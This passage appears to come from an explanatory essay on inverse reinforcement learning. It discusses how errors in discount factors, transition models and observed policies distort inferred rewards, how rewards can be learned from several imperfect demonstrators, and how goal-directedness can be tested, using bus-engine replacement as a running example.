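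The distance between two rewards ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 the rewards rank all policies in the same order, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at about 0.5 the two rankings are nearly unrelated. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead the observer to infer a reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. This holds for all three models in the table, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next.

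The reason is potential shaping. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or make a detour that takes one more period. The detour gives it a reward of 1 immediately and nothing later, so it takes the detour. Its discount factor is 0.9, but an observer who believes it is 0.91 might infer that the detour gives a reward of −909 now and 1,000 next period. At 0.91 these rewards are worth −909 + 910 = 1, so they explain the behaviour just as well. At 0.9 they are worth −909 + 900 = −9, so someone who used them with the correct discount factor would advise the agent against the detour.

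An error of 0.01 has such a large effect here because the inferred reward contains two very large amounts that almost cancel. A sensible analyst would choose a reward of 1 instead. If the analyst knew that no later reward was larger than 10, the same error could change the value of the detour by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, if the true reward satisfies the restriction. Rust's model of Zurcher had only two unknown costs, which helps to explain why a small change in γ barely affected the estimates.

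A slightly wrong belief about transition probabilities can also mislead. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right takes it right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 3 for moving straight right, −3 for moving straight left, and 0 for any other move. A second gives −3 for moving straight right, 3 for moving straight left, 3 for each diagonal move to the right, and −3 for each diagonal move to the left. On the slippery grid, the average reward under either function is 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left. On a grid where the agent doesn't slip, the first function makes it go right and the second makes it go left.

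Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable with limited data. Here too they find that none of the usual softmax models guarantees a good result. If the first owner replaces in 52 of 100 worn periods, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the observer can't be sure whether he prefers to replace or to keep. But if the observer knows the noise level, nearly equal frequencies mean that the two actions are nearly equally good for the owner, and choosing the wrong one reduces his reward only slightly. Skalse and Abate's distance overstates this mistake because it ignores the overall size of the rewards, and so counts a reversed preference as a complete failure even when the preference is very weak.

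Their theorems describe the worst case, and experimental results are more encouraging. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues tested models of many known biases and found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrank as the model improved. Better psychology is therefore still useful, though it offers no guarantee.

### Learning from several imperfect people

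An analyst may not know how someone plans but still have a good idea of how well he does. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use this kind of knowledge in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They observe several people with the same reward and give each a limit ε on how much he could be losing compared with the best policy. The *feasible reward set* consists of every reward under which nobody loses more than his limit.

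The method needs no formula for how people make mistakes. For a given policy, we can calculate the discounted share of time spent on each action in each state. The policy's total reward is the sum of each share multiplied by its reward, so each limit becomes a set of linear inequalities that a computer can handle easily.

The machine shows why someone who performs badly can be informative. Two owners have the same unknown replacement cost R, and each period with a worn machine costs 2 in repairs. The first always replaces, which costs him 2.373R from the worn state at γ = 0.9. The second never does, which costs him 20. Suppose the observer knows that the first loses at most 1 and the second at most 6. Then

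2.373R − 20 ≤ 1 and 20 − 2.373R ≤ 6

so R is between 5.90 and 8.85. The first owner alone would have given only the upper limit.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding another person never enlarges the feasible set. The set must shrink if the new person tries actions nobody else has tried and has a small enough limit. If some mixture of the observed people behaves almost optimally and has a low average limit, the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. A similar guarantee sometimes holds even if nobody is close to optimal, provided that the observed people's different failings rule out enough wrong rewards.

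Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which two established methods do badly: the maximum-entropy method with a separate noise level for each person, and a method that learns from a ranking of the people. Both tend to keep making an error of a fixed size even when the feasible set becomes almost exactly right. They also tested their own method on grid worlds and on training language models, and the results agreed with the theory.

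This inference about R depends on the limits being correct. If the observer assumed that the second owner lost at most 3, R would have to be at least 7.16. If R is actually 6, the observer has ruled out the true value, and the data would not reveal the error. The limits are therefore normative assumptions as well, though an analyst may be able to check them against exam results, accident records or profits.

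A small limit excludes the account with reversed signs, since an owner who always chose what was worst for him would lose a lot. But it doesn't exclude a reward that is the same for every action in every state, because then no choice can lose him anything. Kim and colleagues have to add further conditions to avoid such uninformative rewards.

### Testing whether an agent optimises anything

The methods so far infer an agent's reward by assuming that it has one. A river also follows a predictable path to the sea, but few people would infer preferences from that path. A test of whether a system is worth describing in terms of goals would be useful.

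*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting a system's behaviour. The system can be described as a *device*, which responds to its inputs by some fixed rule, or as an *agent*, which chooses actions to achieve a goal. The observer gives each description a prior probability, works out how well it predicts the behaviour, and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that the system is better described as an agent.

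The bus records allow a rough version of this test. Suppose Rust's forward-looking model and a simple habit start with equal probability. For the 1975 buses, the forward-looking model ends with a probability of 87 per cent against a habit based on mileage, but less than 67 per cent against one based on the square root of mileage. The result depends heavily on which devices the observer considers, and a device with a suitable rule can imitate any agent.

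In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They start with a known utility function, which plays the role of the reward. For each level of expected utility the agent could attain, they find the policy with the highest entropy. These are softmax policies with different amounts of noise. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's behaviour and compare its predictions with random guessing. The aim is to measure how unlikely it is that the agent's performance is an accident.

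Suppose an owner faces ten different prices once each. Replacing is the better choice at six of them, and the better choice is always better by the same amount. If an owner chooses correctly every time, his choices are predictable from his costs alone. This saves one bit per decision compared with guessing, so he scores 10 bits. An owner who always replaces is right six times out of ten, so his costs predict his choices only slightly better than chance. He scores 0.29 bits, and someone who tosses a coin scores zero.

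An owner who chooses wrongly every time also scores 10 bits, because the definition includes the lowest attainable utility as well as the highest. His costs predict his behaviour perfectly, but in reverse. The measure therefore shows that his costs are relevant to what he does, but not that he is trying to keep them low.

When the utility function is unknown, the observer has to search for one that gives a high score. If any function is allowed, one that rewards replacing will give the habitual owner a score of 10 bits too. So, as with the helmsman's costs, the observer has to limit the possible goals before seeing the behaviour.

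*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott's definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It also finds problems with looking for goals inside the system, where it is unclear what should count as a goal. It suggests studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

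A score can be useful even though it depends on the observer's choices. Two observers who agree in advance on a utility function and a set of alternatives will get the same score from the same behaviour. For the machine's owner, they could agree to use his actual bills and to compare cost minimisation with habit, then vary the price and see which predicts his decisions better.
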